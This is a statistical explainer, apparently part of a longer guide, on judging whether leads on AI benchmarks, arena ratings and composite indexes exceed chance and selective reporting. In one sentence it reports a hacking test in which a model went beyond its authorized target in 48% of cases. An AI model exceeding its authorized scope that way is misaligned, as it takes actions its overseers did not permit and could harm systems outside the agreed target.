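Models of similar ability tend to solve the same tasks. Tasks that both models solved or both failed give no information about which is better. A paired comparison looks only at the tasks on which they disagree. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only model A solved and $c$ the number that only model B solved. Model A's lead is then $b-c$ tasks. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the lead would have a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c}$. McNemar's test divides the lead by this error:

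$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a p-value under 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

Suppose one model leads by 20 tasks out of 500, or 4 points. If the leader alone solved 30 tasks and the rival alone solved 10, $z$ is 3.2 and the p-value is about 0.002. If those counts are 110 and 90, $z$ is 1.4 and the p-value is about 0.16, even though both models' scores could be the same as in the first case.

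In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) gives an example from the top ten models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions. The models ranked seventh and eighth were 0.91 points apart, and those ranked eighth and ninth were 0.86 points apart. Detecting the 0.91-point gap reliably would take about 4,600 questions, but the 0.86-point gap would take about 13,100, more than the test has. The numbers differ so much, even though the gaps are almost the same size, because the seventh and eighth models were much more alike in which questions they got right and wrong than the eighth and ninth were.

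OpenAI's table doesn't give the number of disagreements for any row, but a reader can almost work it out for FrontierMath Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the set has 43 problems, two of which are public, and Epoch normally reports results on the other 41. Astra's score of 97.6% matches 40 out of 41, and Claude Fable 5.1's score of 87.8% matches 36 out of 41. No whole number of problems out of 43 gives either percentage. Astra's 9.8-point lead is therefore four problems.

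Astra failed only one problem. If Fable failed it too, their results differed on four problems, all in Astra's favor. A fair coin lands the same way four times in a row with probability $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 0.125$, which is the exact two-sided p-value. If Fable solved the problem that Astra failed, their results differed on six problems, five of them in Astra's favor, and the p-value is 0.22. Both p-values are above the usual 0.05 threshold.

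The $z$ formula would give a p-value of 0.046 for a 4–0 split, just under the threshold. But that formula is an approximation for larger numbers of disagreements, and with only four it is better to count the possibilities exactly. Kotawala's simulations show that the exact test is somewhat cautious, so its p-value of 0.125 may be a little high. A less cautious version, called mid-p, gives 0.06. Because the p-value depends so much on the choice of test, a 4–0 split is weak evidence of a real difference.

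The 9.8-point gap is still evidence, and it remains the best single estimate of Astra's lead over Fable 5.1. Astra may well be better at this kind of mathematics, but the set is too small to rule out luck. Claude Opus 5 solved 30 problems (73.2%), and Astra's ten-problem lead over it has a p-value of 0.002 or 0.006, depending on whether Opus 5 solved the problem that Astra failed.

The same arithmetic gives a quick check for any benchmark on which each model had one attempt per task. A lead of fewer than six tasks can't pass the exact test at the 0.05 level. Even if the leader solved every task on which the two models' results differed, the p-value would be 0.063 for a lead of five tasks and 0.031 for a lead of six. Six tasks are 15 points on FrontierMath Tier 4 and about 5 points on a test the size of DeepSWE.

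### Choice of tasks and luck in each run

Chance enters a score in two ways. The benchmark's authors could have written a different set of tasks, some of which would have suited one model better. And a model often gives different answers when it attempts the same task again. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. If each model attempts every task $K$ times and the tester averages the results, the standard error of the difference is

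$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{tasks}} + V_{\text{runs}}/K}{n}}$$

where $V_{\text{tasks}}$ measures how much the gap between the models' true success rates varies from task to task, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ measures how much the results vary between attempts at the same task. More runs shrink only the second part. After a thousand runs a tester would know almost exactly how the models compare on these tasks, but would have learned nothing about how they compare on others.

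Wang illustrates this with two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Even if each model always gave the same answer to the same question, each score could easily have been 5 points higher or lower with different questions, so the two-question lead is weak evidence that the second model is better.

Run-to-run variation can also be large. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article about tests on the original set of 48 problems, reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems through the ChatGPT website and six through the interface for programmers. They were not the same six. It solved eight different problems in total, which means that each run solved two that the other missed. The model disagreed with itself on four problems, as many as the minimum number of disagreements between Astra and Fable 5.1 on the newer set. (The two runs used different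 harnesses, which may explain part of this.)

Wang measured both sources of noise across many benchmarks and found that, in paired comparisons, run-to-run variation was usually larger than the variation from the choice of tasks, so averaging over several runs is worthwhile. On HumanEval, an older coding test with 164 problems, two typical models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to reach a p-value of 0.05 if the tester treats their scores as independent. A paired comparison lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over enough runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests that mark answers as correct or incorrect, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of grading.

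Wang also offers a shortcut for readers who don't have results for each task. On many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For two models that solve about 70% of tasks, with one attempt each, this gives:

| Number of tasks | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for a p-value of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 7.2 points | 14.0 points |
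| 113 | 4.3 points | 8.4 points |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 12,032 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |

DeepSWE's standard practice is to run every task four times. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it used, but neither 74.1% nor 72.7% corresponds to a whole number of the 113 tasks, so both are presumably averages. By Wang's shortcut, the gap between Astra and Sol would have a standard error of about 4.1 points with a single run. Four runs would cut that to 2.1 points at best, if none of the noise came from the choice of tasks. Even then, the 1.4-point gap would be smaller than one standard error. Reliably detecting a gap that small with four runs would take at least 1,900 tasks.

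Readers should also check what a published error range covers. The ranges on the DeepSWE leaderboard reflect only run-to-run variation, so they understate the full uncertainty. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 70% ± 4 and GPT-5.5 followed with 67% ± 6, according to a copy of the leaderboard in theanonymousone's *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (2026). Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench for also reporting only run-to-run variation.

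### Related tasks count for less

All of these formulas assume that the tasks are unrelated, but many benchmarks take groups of tasks from the same source. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and Willison counted 231 that come from a single project, the web framework Django. A model that is good at Django tasks will do better on many of them, so they provide less information about coding in general than 231 tasks from different projects would.

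Statisticians call such groups clusters. If the average cluster has $m$ tasks, and $r$ measures how similar the gap between the models is within a cluster (from 0 for no similarity to 1 for complete similarity), a tester needs more tasks by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)r$$

Even a small $r$ matters when clusters are large. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 859 per subject. Among the models Kotawala compared, fourth and fifth place were 6.6 points apart. Detecting that gap would take 432 questions if they were unrelated. But the lead came mostly from certain subjects, and the resulting $r$ of 0.036 raised the number needed to 13,621, more than the test has. For comparing these two models across subjects in general, the whole test gave only about as much information as 380 unrelated questions.

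Neuhof and Benjamini found a similar effect on MMLU, an older test of 57 subjects. They compared 15 models using 100 questions from each subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they counted every answer as a separate observation, they could assign each model a distinct rank. When they averaged each model's results by subject and treated each subject as one observation, the ranks overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. Treating each wording as one observation left the ranks nearly as distinct as in the first analysis, so in this case the mix of subjects was the main source of uncertainty in the ranks.

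DeepSWE largely avoids this problem because its 113 tasks come from 91 code repositories. That averages 1.2 tasks per repository, so clustering by repository can't add much to the error. The tasks could still be related in other ways, for example by programming language.

### Whether a fixed test needs an error range

Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems and Fable 5.1 solved 36. One could object that this gap has no sampling error, because both models were tested on every problem in the set and nobody drew those problems at random from a larger collection. An opinion poll does have sampling error, because the pollster questions only some of the voters.

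Kotawala agrees in part, accepting that if the claim is only about these exact tasks, the gap is a fixed quantity and needs no hypothesis test. Wang makes a similar concession but points out that the model might do better or worse on the same tasks in another run. Wang also accepts that one result is enough when a task matters for its own sake, such as solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

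But developers rarely limit their claims in this way. OpenAI's claim for Astra is about software engineering in general, not the 113 tasks in DeepSWE. Customers will give the model other tasks, so the choice of tasks is part of the uncertainty. The objection is still a fair criticism of the formulas, which treat the tasks as a random sample from a wider population, when benchmark authors usually choose them by hand. A standard error estimates how much scores would vary between sets of similar tasks, but not how well those tasks represent anyone's actual work, so the real uncertainty about a broad claim is usually greater than the formula suggests.

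Huang relies less on random sampling and instead checks how scores change when the mix of tasks changes. On SWE-bench Verified, two of the top submissions solved 79.2% and 78.8% of the tasks, a difference of two tasks. When Huang gave each of the 12 code repositories equal weight, their scores became 76.8% and 78.0%, reversing their order. Equal weighting is debatable because, by Willison's count, one repository supplies only a single task, which would then make up a twelfth of the score. But the original weighting, in which Django makes up 46% of the test, is no less arbitrary.

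### How many published leads pass

Kotawala applied the paired comparison to two public leaderboards and used a stricter standard than a p-value of 0.05. A gap counts as resolved only if it is at least 2.8 times its standard error. If the true gap were that large, a new test of the same size would detect it 80% of the time. A gap with a p-value below 0.05 can still fail this standard. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions, a 0.46-point gap between two models had a p-value of 0.049 by an approximate calculation and 0.054 by an exact one. HellaSwag had only about half the questions needed to resolve that gap.

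By this standard, four of the nine gaps between neighbors in the MMLU-Pro top ten were unresolved, even with 12,032 questions. The number rose to six when Kotawala treated the subjects as clusters, but six is a rough figure because other ways of grouping the questions gave between five and nine. The other leaderboard covered five small, openly available models on four tests. Of its 40 comparisons, 11 were unresolved: all seven gaps of 2 points or less, four of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points, and none of the larger ones.

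The models in these comparisons are well behind the current frontier, but whether a gap is larger than chance depends more on the number of tasks and the overlap between the models' answers than on the models' general strength. Most tests of agents have far fewer tasks than MMLU-Pro, and Wang notes that the leading ones often have under 1,000. Eight of Astra's 21 leads over its best rival in the launch table are smaller than 5 points. Some of those may be larger than chance would explain if the benchmarks have many tasks, but a reader shouldn't assume so without knowing the number. Astra's 75.5-point lead over Opus 5 on SRE-Bench would be too large to attribute to chance even if the test had only 20 tasks.

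### Many comparisons in one table

At a significance threshold of 0.05, one in 20 comparisons between equally good models will look significant by luck. Across 40 independent comparisons, that means two false alarms on average and an 87% chance of at least one ($1-0.95^{40}$). Only 27 rows in the Astra table allow a comparison with a rival, which lowers the chance to 75%. A reader who picks the most impressive row after seeing the whole table is likely to pick one whose lead is partly luck.

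The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 40 comparisons, a p-value must be below 0.00125 to count as significant. The $z$ needed rises from 1.96 to 3.23, and a tester needs about 2.1 times as many tasks to detect the same gap. On a test with one attempt per task, the minimum significant lead rises from six tasks to 11, so Astra's ten-problem lead over Opus 5 on FrontierMath would fall just short. Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms and never finds fewer real differences than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold.

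Corrections like these can remove most of the clear differences in a ranking. Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten submissions on SWE-bench Verified, giving each repository equal weight. Compared individually, five pairs had a clear winner that led by at least 2 points, one pair's result depended on the weighting, and 39 were too close to call. When Huang treated all 45 as a single family of comparisons, no pair had a clear winner. Some of that uncertainty comes from the equal weighting, which gives repositories with few tasks a lot of influence.

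A claim such as "state of the art on six benchmarks" needs a correction for multiple comparisons, and so does a ranking of many models. A buyer who decided in advance to look only at Terminal-Bench is making one comparison and doesn't need one. For rankings, the bootstrap, a common way to estimate the uncertainty of a rank, can also be unreliable. It repeatedly draws new sets of tasks from the original set and ranks the models again each time. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini found that when some models were truly tied, the bootstrap's ranges contained the correct rank only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for a method based on paired comparisons with Holm's correction.

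Many small leads can together be evidence of a general lead. If each row were a fair coin toss, a split at least as uneven as Astra's 21 wins and five losses would occur about once in 400 tables. That is stronger evidence of a general lead than any single close row, and each row compares Astra with the best of up to four rivals. But the rows aren't independent (three are ARC-AGI tests and two are versions of FrontierCode), and OpenAI chose which rows to include. None of these calculations corrects for that choice, or for OpenAI's practice of reporting each model's best result at any effort setting.

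### Scores close to 100%

The same gap in points removes a larger share of failures near the top of the scale. Improving from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's failures, while improving from 90% to 95% removes half. This makes a large difference in long jobs. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds independently 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time.

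It therefore helps to subtract high scores from 100 and compare the failure rates. Astra leads by 0.7 points on both GPQA Diamond and BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. On GPQA Diamond, its failure rate is 4.0%, which is 15% lower than Gemini 3.8 Flash's 4.7%. On BrowseComp, its failure rate is 8.5%, only 8% lower than Opus 5's 9.2%. Astra's 4.6-point lead over Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 is more impressive than it looks, because its failure rate is 5.0%, almost half of Opus 5's 9.6%.

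Failure rates are also unreliable when they depend on a handful of tasks. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 failed five problems and Astra failed one, a ratio of five to one. If Astra had failed one more, the ratio would have been 2.5 to one. The last few failures can also come from faulty tasks, in which case the comparison has little to do with ability.

For a score of exactly 100%, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, wrongly implying certainty. It is better to find the highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time. For $n$ independent tasks, this is about $3/n$, so a model with a perfect score on 40 tasks could still have a true failure rate of around 7%. The same limit applies to zeros in tests of bad behavior. OpenAI reports that Astra went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases in a hacking test, compared with 48% for Sol. The improvement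 is clearly real unless the test was very small, but the launch page doesn't give the number of cases, so a reader can't tell whether the remaining risk is below one in ten or below one in a thousand.

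## Read arena ratings and composite indexes

Launch announcements often cite arena ratings and composite indexes alongside individual test scores. An arena rating is based on people or AI models choosing between pairs of answers. A composite index combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number. Both are convenient summaries, but they make it easy to misjudge how much a lead matters.

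### How votes become a rating

In a preference arena, a visitor types a request and sees answers from two models without knowing which is which. The visitor votes for the better answer, and only then does the arena reveal the names. Once it has thousands of votes, the operator usually fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Most arenas convert these strengths to the Elo scale, familiar from chess. If one model's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, its expected win rate against the other is

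$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A model with a 2-point lead is expected to win about 50.3% of votes against its rival. The expected win rate rises to 56.6% with a 46-point lead, 64% with a 100-point lead, and 91% with a 400-point lead. If two models met only each other, an observed split of 50.3 to 49.7 would need about 116,000 votes to reach a p-value of 0.05, while a split of 56.6 to 43.4 would need only about 220. A company with a 2-point lead can truthfully say its model is in first place, but few users would notice the difference.

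A rating is informative only when compared with other ratings on the same scale. On GDPval-AA, its version of OpenAI's test of professional tasks, Artificial Analysis once set human experts at 1,000 and later anchored the scale by setting one DeepSeek model at 1,600. Even gaps between models on the same scale can change. AA-Briefcase, another of the company's tests, asks models to complete long business projects and has AI judges compare the resulting files. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* put Opus 5 146 points ahead of Fable 5 on that test, 1,720 to 1,574. Figures that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 1 September imply a lead of 113 points. A rating depends on all the comparisons in the pool, so adding new models can change it even if the rated model stays the same.

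### What voters and judges can tell

Voters are good at judging what they can see, such as whether an explanation is clear or a web page looks attractive. They are much less likely to notice an invented citation, a subtle error in a proof or a program that fails on unusual input. They also tend to favor longer answers with headings and lists, even when the content is no better. An operator can estimate this effect by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

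$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = s_A - s_B + \beta(x_A - x_B)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that A wins, $s$ is a model's strength, $x$ is the length of its answer (or a measure of formatting), and $\beta$ is the effect of length on votes. The adjusted strengths estimate who would win if both answers were equally long. Chatbot Arena, the best-known preference arena, makes an adjustment of this kind. This is imperfect because some answers are longer for good reason, and no adjustment for style can reveal errors that voters missed. Developers can also report arena ratings selectively if they can test several private variants and publish only the best.

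The same model can rank differently on test scores and in human preference ratings. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, GPT-5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 60 points, 3 ahead of its closest rivals, but fell behind competitors on subjective evaluations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* puts OpenAI in 10th place in the Text Arena.

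AI judges raise similar problems. AA-Briefcase rates analysis and presentation separately, and the two ratings can favor different models. In September, Artificial Analysis rated Claude Fable 5.1 at 2,025 for analysis and Opus 5 at 1,980, a gap that corresponds to a 56% win rate for Fable. On presentation, Opus 5 led by 1,572 to 1,495, which corresponds to a 61% win rate. If judges cast a single vote for the better file instead, the winner would depend on how much weight each judge gave to appearance.

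AA-Briefcase also has pass/fail checks. For these, the judges see the submitted files but not the external sources the files cite. Artificial Analysis tells the judges to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, not that the sources support the claims, so a convincing false citation could pass.

The company now allows for mistakes by the judges when it fits the ratings. Its method, Crowd-BT, adds a quality parameter $\eta$, the probability that a judge picks the answer that deserves to win. The predicted win rate becomes

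$$P = \eta E + (1-\eta)(1-E)$$

With $\eta = 0.9$, a model with a 46-point lead would win 55.3% of comparisons instead of 56.6%. A gap in Crowd-BT ratings therefore means a slightly smaller advantage in actual votes than the standard formula predicts.

### How the Intelligence Index is built

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, has nine tests in four categories, each worth a quarter of the total:

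| Category | Test | Weight | Tasks | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 (business projects) | 15% | 91 | 1 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 5% | 657 | 1 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) | 15% | 132 | 3 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 10% | 66 | 3 |
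| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research workflows) | 15% | 70 | 3 |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 40 | 5 |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 (factual knowledge) | 15% | 3,000 | 1 |
| General | HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 1,000 | 1 |

AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a model can lower it by declining to answer. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the Elo rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. A 100-point Elo lead is worth 0.75 points on the index. Artificial Analysis freezes this score when it adds a model to the index, so later changes in the Elo rating don't affect the model's total.

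A benchmark's weight in the index depends little on how many tasks it contains. A model gains one index point by solving four more CritPt problems or answering 300 more AA-Omniscience questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis gives confidence intervals for some of its Elo ratings. For the index as a whole, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) describes scores of 61 and 60 as "effectively tied." The number of tasks gives a rough upper limit on the error. If the tasks are independent, the standard error on a test with $n$ tasks is at most $50/\sqrt{n}$ points. Combining the weighted errors of the eight tests other than AA-Briefcase gives a standard error of at most about 1.5 index points. Nearly all of that comes from the two coding and two science tests, which make up half of the index but together have only 308 tasks.

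Wang's shortcut gives the gap between two models a similar standard error, so a lead may have to reach about 3 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Repeated attempts lower that threshold and AA-Briefcase raises it, by amounts that outsiders can't easily estimate. Either way, one-point gaps deserve little attention. On version 5.0, for example, Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.1 at 50 with xhigh effort and 49 with max effort, although max uses more computation.

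### How the Epoch Capabilities Index differs

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't average percentages. Epoch AI estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, choosing the values that best fit all the available scores. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with ability. Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 130 and 155, both with $\alpha = 0.1$. A score of 90% on the easier one implies an ability of about 152, while 50% on the harder one implies 155. The lower percentage is evidence of a stronger model.

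This approach can compare models that took different tests, as long as other models' results connect those tests. Saturated benchmarks also matter less, because the curve is almost flat near 100%, where differences in ability barely change the score. Epoch AI publishes a confidence interval for each model. But a single ability number can't show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another, and Epoch AI must still choose which benchmarks to include.

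In September, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index, while Fable 5.1 led the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. The two indexes use different scales, so the sizes of those leads aren't comparable.

### The case for an index

A composite index reduces the effect of a problem with any one test. The choice of harness changed Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points, but it would change an index that gave that test a 10% weight by only 3.7 points. Chance errors on different tests also partly cancel out, and tuning a model for nine tests would be harder than tuning it for one. Tests with private tasks or answers made up 45% of the weight in version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's index, according to the company's announcement.

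Averaging doesn't remove problems that the tests share. The Intelligence Index is mostly in English, and GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, grades tests worth 30% of it. Much of that grading only compares answers with a key, which leaves limited room for favoritism, but a systematic error by the grader could still affect several tests at once.

An average can also hide a loss that matters to a particular buyer. On Artificial Analysis' separate Coding Agent Index, Astra scored 62 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55 (*GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). Astra won on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 56% to 37%, but lost on DeepSWE, 68% to 72%. Astra's lead over Sol on DeepSWE in OpenAI's launch table was within chance error, so it isn't surprising that another tester found the opposite order.

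### One comparison on three versions

Artificial Analysis used nine versions of the Intelligence Index in 2026, four of which it introduced in September. As models improve, it replaces tests that no longer distinguish between them, which usually lowers scores. Opus 5's score fell from 63 in August to 51 in September because the tests became harder. Even a minor revision can change one model's score more than others'. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its graders and updated one test for version 4.1.1, most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

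The comparison between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at max effort, reversed completely:

| Index version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 65.7 | 61.2 | −4.5 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | about 0 |
| 5.0 | 49 | 57 | +8 |

Between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3 of its index, Artificial Analysis added AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf and AutomationBench-AA, and replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0. Fable 5.1 had scored 91.4% on the old Terminal-Bench, the highest score Artificial Analysis had measured at that point, so a rival could have beaten it by at most 8.6 points. On the new version, Astra led 59% to 52%. Astra also had the highest scores on AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf.

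The same change turned Astra's tie with Sol into a 6-point lead. Multiplying each gap that Artificial Analysis reports by the test's weight gives its contribution to the lead. Terminal-Bench 4.0 contributes 1.9 points (a gap of 19 at a weight of 10%). A fall in the hallucination rate from 92% to 51% adds about 2. AA-Briefcase adds about 0.7 if the current conversion from Elo applied then, and AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf and factual accuracy each add about 0.4. More than half of the lead therefore came from tests that version 4.1.1 didn't include.

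The move to version 5.0 is harder to break down. Astra already led on three of the tests that stayed, and Artificial Analysis halved the weight of one of them, GDP.pdf, so those tests can't explain Astra's new 8-point lead. Most of the change must come from the tests that Artificial Analysis added, revised or removed. FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, both new, make up 30% of the index. The company also dropped GDPval-AA, on which Fable 5.1 had set a record and Astra had scored about 45 Elo points below Sol.

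Effort settings explain little of the reversal, since Fable 5.1 gains only one point at its better effort level. Its safeguards may explain more. On version 4.1.1, fallback models produced about 4% of its output tokens. That share could well be higher on version 5.0, because 19 of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science are in the life sciences and Anthropic's classifiers often block biology.

Artificial Analysis describes the September changes as part of a planned move to version 5, so there is no reason to think it chose them to help Astra. But anyone quoting the index needs to give the version. Raschka (2026), whose gallery of model architectures includes the index, keeps scores from different versions separate and dates each set. Scores on the Coding Agent Index also depend on the version. In July, OpenAI announced a record score of 80 for Sol, 2.8 points above Fable 5, but by September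 Sol's score was 55.

### The standings in November 2026

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October with 59, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). A one-point gap is a tie by Artificial Analysis's own standard, although Tom's Hardware called it a narrow win. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with 65, and GPT-6.2 Astra came second with 62. Google followed on 18 November with Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis describes as a small improvement on Carbon at about 17% lower cost per task.

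In the worst case, chance might produce a lead about as large as Fable 5.2's 3-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2's 6-point lead over Carbon is less likely to be due to chance, but Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task at max effort, 3.4 times Carbon's price of about $7.76.

Costs also depend on the index version. Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task on version 4.1.1, $7.63 on version 4.3 and $12.99 on version 5.0, as the tasks became longer and harder. But its cost relative to GPT-6 Astra hardly changed between the last two versions. Astra cost 43% as much on version 4.3 and 48% as much on version 5.0, where Artificial Analysis lists it at $6.24. In this case, the cost comparison was more consistent across versions than the ranking by score.

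The effort setting can matter more than the choice between leading models. On version 5.0, GPT-6 Astra scores 43 at low effort, 52 at medium, 55 at high and 57 at max. Going from high to max adds 2 points but raises the time per task from 8 minutes to 19. The default is medium, so customers who don't change it get a model that scores 5 points below the headline figure.

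## Look for what the developer left out

An independent index applies one fixed set of tests to every model, but a developer can see its results before deciding which to publish. Selective reporting means publishing the favorable results from a larger set that the developer measured or could have measured. Checking the published numbers won't reveal selective reporting, because every one of them can be correct.

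The developer can choose which benchmarks to report, which version and subset of each to use, and which rivals to include. It can test a different version of its model from the one customers get, or choose the effort setting after seeing which scores best. It can also choose whether to plot scores against cost, as OpenAI did for GPT-6.2 Astra, or against time. OpenAI reported that on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. It gave no times for rivals.

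Even the day of the test can affect how models rank. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 everyday tasks on leading models once a day in the second half of August. The top three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, frequently swapped places.

### Why the best of several results is too high

Suppose a model's true score is 60% at each of five effort settings, so the setting makes no difference. The standard error is 4 points, about what a test with 150 tasks gives. Some of the five measured scores will be too high by chance and others too low, and the highest will probably be one of those that are too high. If $k$ scores have the same true value $\mu$ and independent standard errors $\sigma$, the expected best score is

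$$E[\text{best}] = \mu + \sigma m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the average of the largest of $k$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. For five draws it is 1.16, so the expected best score is about 64.7%. Any one setting has a 16% chance of scoring above 64%, but the chance that at least one of the five does is 58%.

| Results to choose from | $m_k$ | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0% |
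| 2 | 0.56 | 62.3% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 64.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 66.2% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 68.0% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 69.0% |

OpenAI describes this procedure when it notes that the scores in the Astra table "are the maximum at any effort." The bias there is probably smaller than 4.7 points. Effort usually affects ability, and when one setting is much better than the others, its high score mostly reflects real ability. All the settings are also tested on the same tasks, so tasks that happen to suit the model raise all the scores together. If half of the variance is shared, the independent part of the error falls from 4 points to 2.8, and the expected excess falls from 4.7 points to 3.3.

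That is still enough to matter for the eight Astra leads smaller than 5 points. If the rivals' scores are also the best of several, the biases partly cancel. But those scores come from different publishers, who may have tried fewer settings than OpenAI did with its own model. The bias hardly matters when the lead is large. ARC Prize's six Provider Adapter scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 average 98.3%, and OpenAI's table lists the highest, 99.9%.

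A tester can remove much of the bias by using one set of runs to choose a setting and reporting that setting's score from a new set. A tester can also publish the score at every setting, as ARC Prize does, so that readers can see how much the choice mattered.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The same problem arises when a company can test many versions of a model and publish one rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They disclose that many of them work at Cohere, a developer whose models compete there. They combined data from 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected a sample of votes from January to March 2025 and traced the anonymous models in it to their makers.

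Meta tested 27 private variants in the three months before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same period. Including the separate leaderboard for images, Meta tested 43. The companies could see how each variant performed and didn't have to release all of them. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs.

To see what a company gains from this, they submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

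The paper's simulation is less convincing. In one passage the gain is about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another it is about 50 points from testing 20. By the formula above, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between the variants' ratings, and the second only about 27. The size of the gain therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed spread.

LMArena made this objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected it to vanish as new votes arrived. That is plausible. A rating based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would be rated about 14 points too high. An 11-point advantage means winning 51.6% of votes.

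LMArena also pointed out that the ranges for the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is noise. This is true, but it doesn't address the complaint, because a company that can choose between two noisy ratings will choose the higher one.

The two sides also disagree about whether the practice is fair. If voters like some of the 27 variants more than others, picking the favorite produces a model that voters prefer, and LMArena considers this a benefit of testing. Singh and colleagues object that only some companies seem to have known they could do it. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that every provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It didn't dispute the count of 27, which is also in the abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The statistical bias was probably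 smaller than the simulation suggests, but voters and readers had no way to know how many variants a company had tested to get its rating.

Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers trained a small model on a mixture containing 70% arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena noted that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the gain with human voters could be quite different.

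### The Llama 4 entry and the rules since

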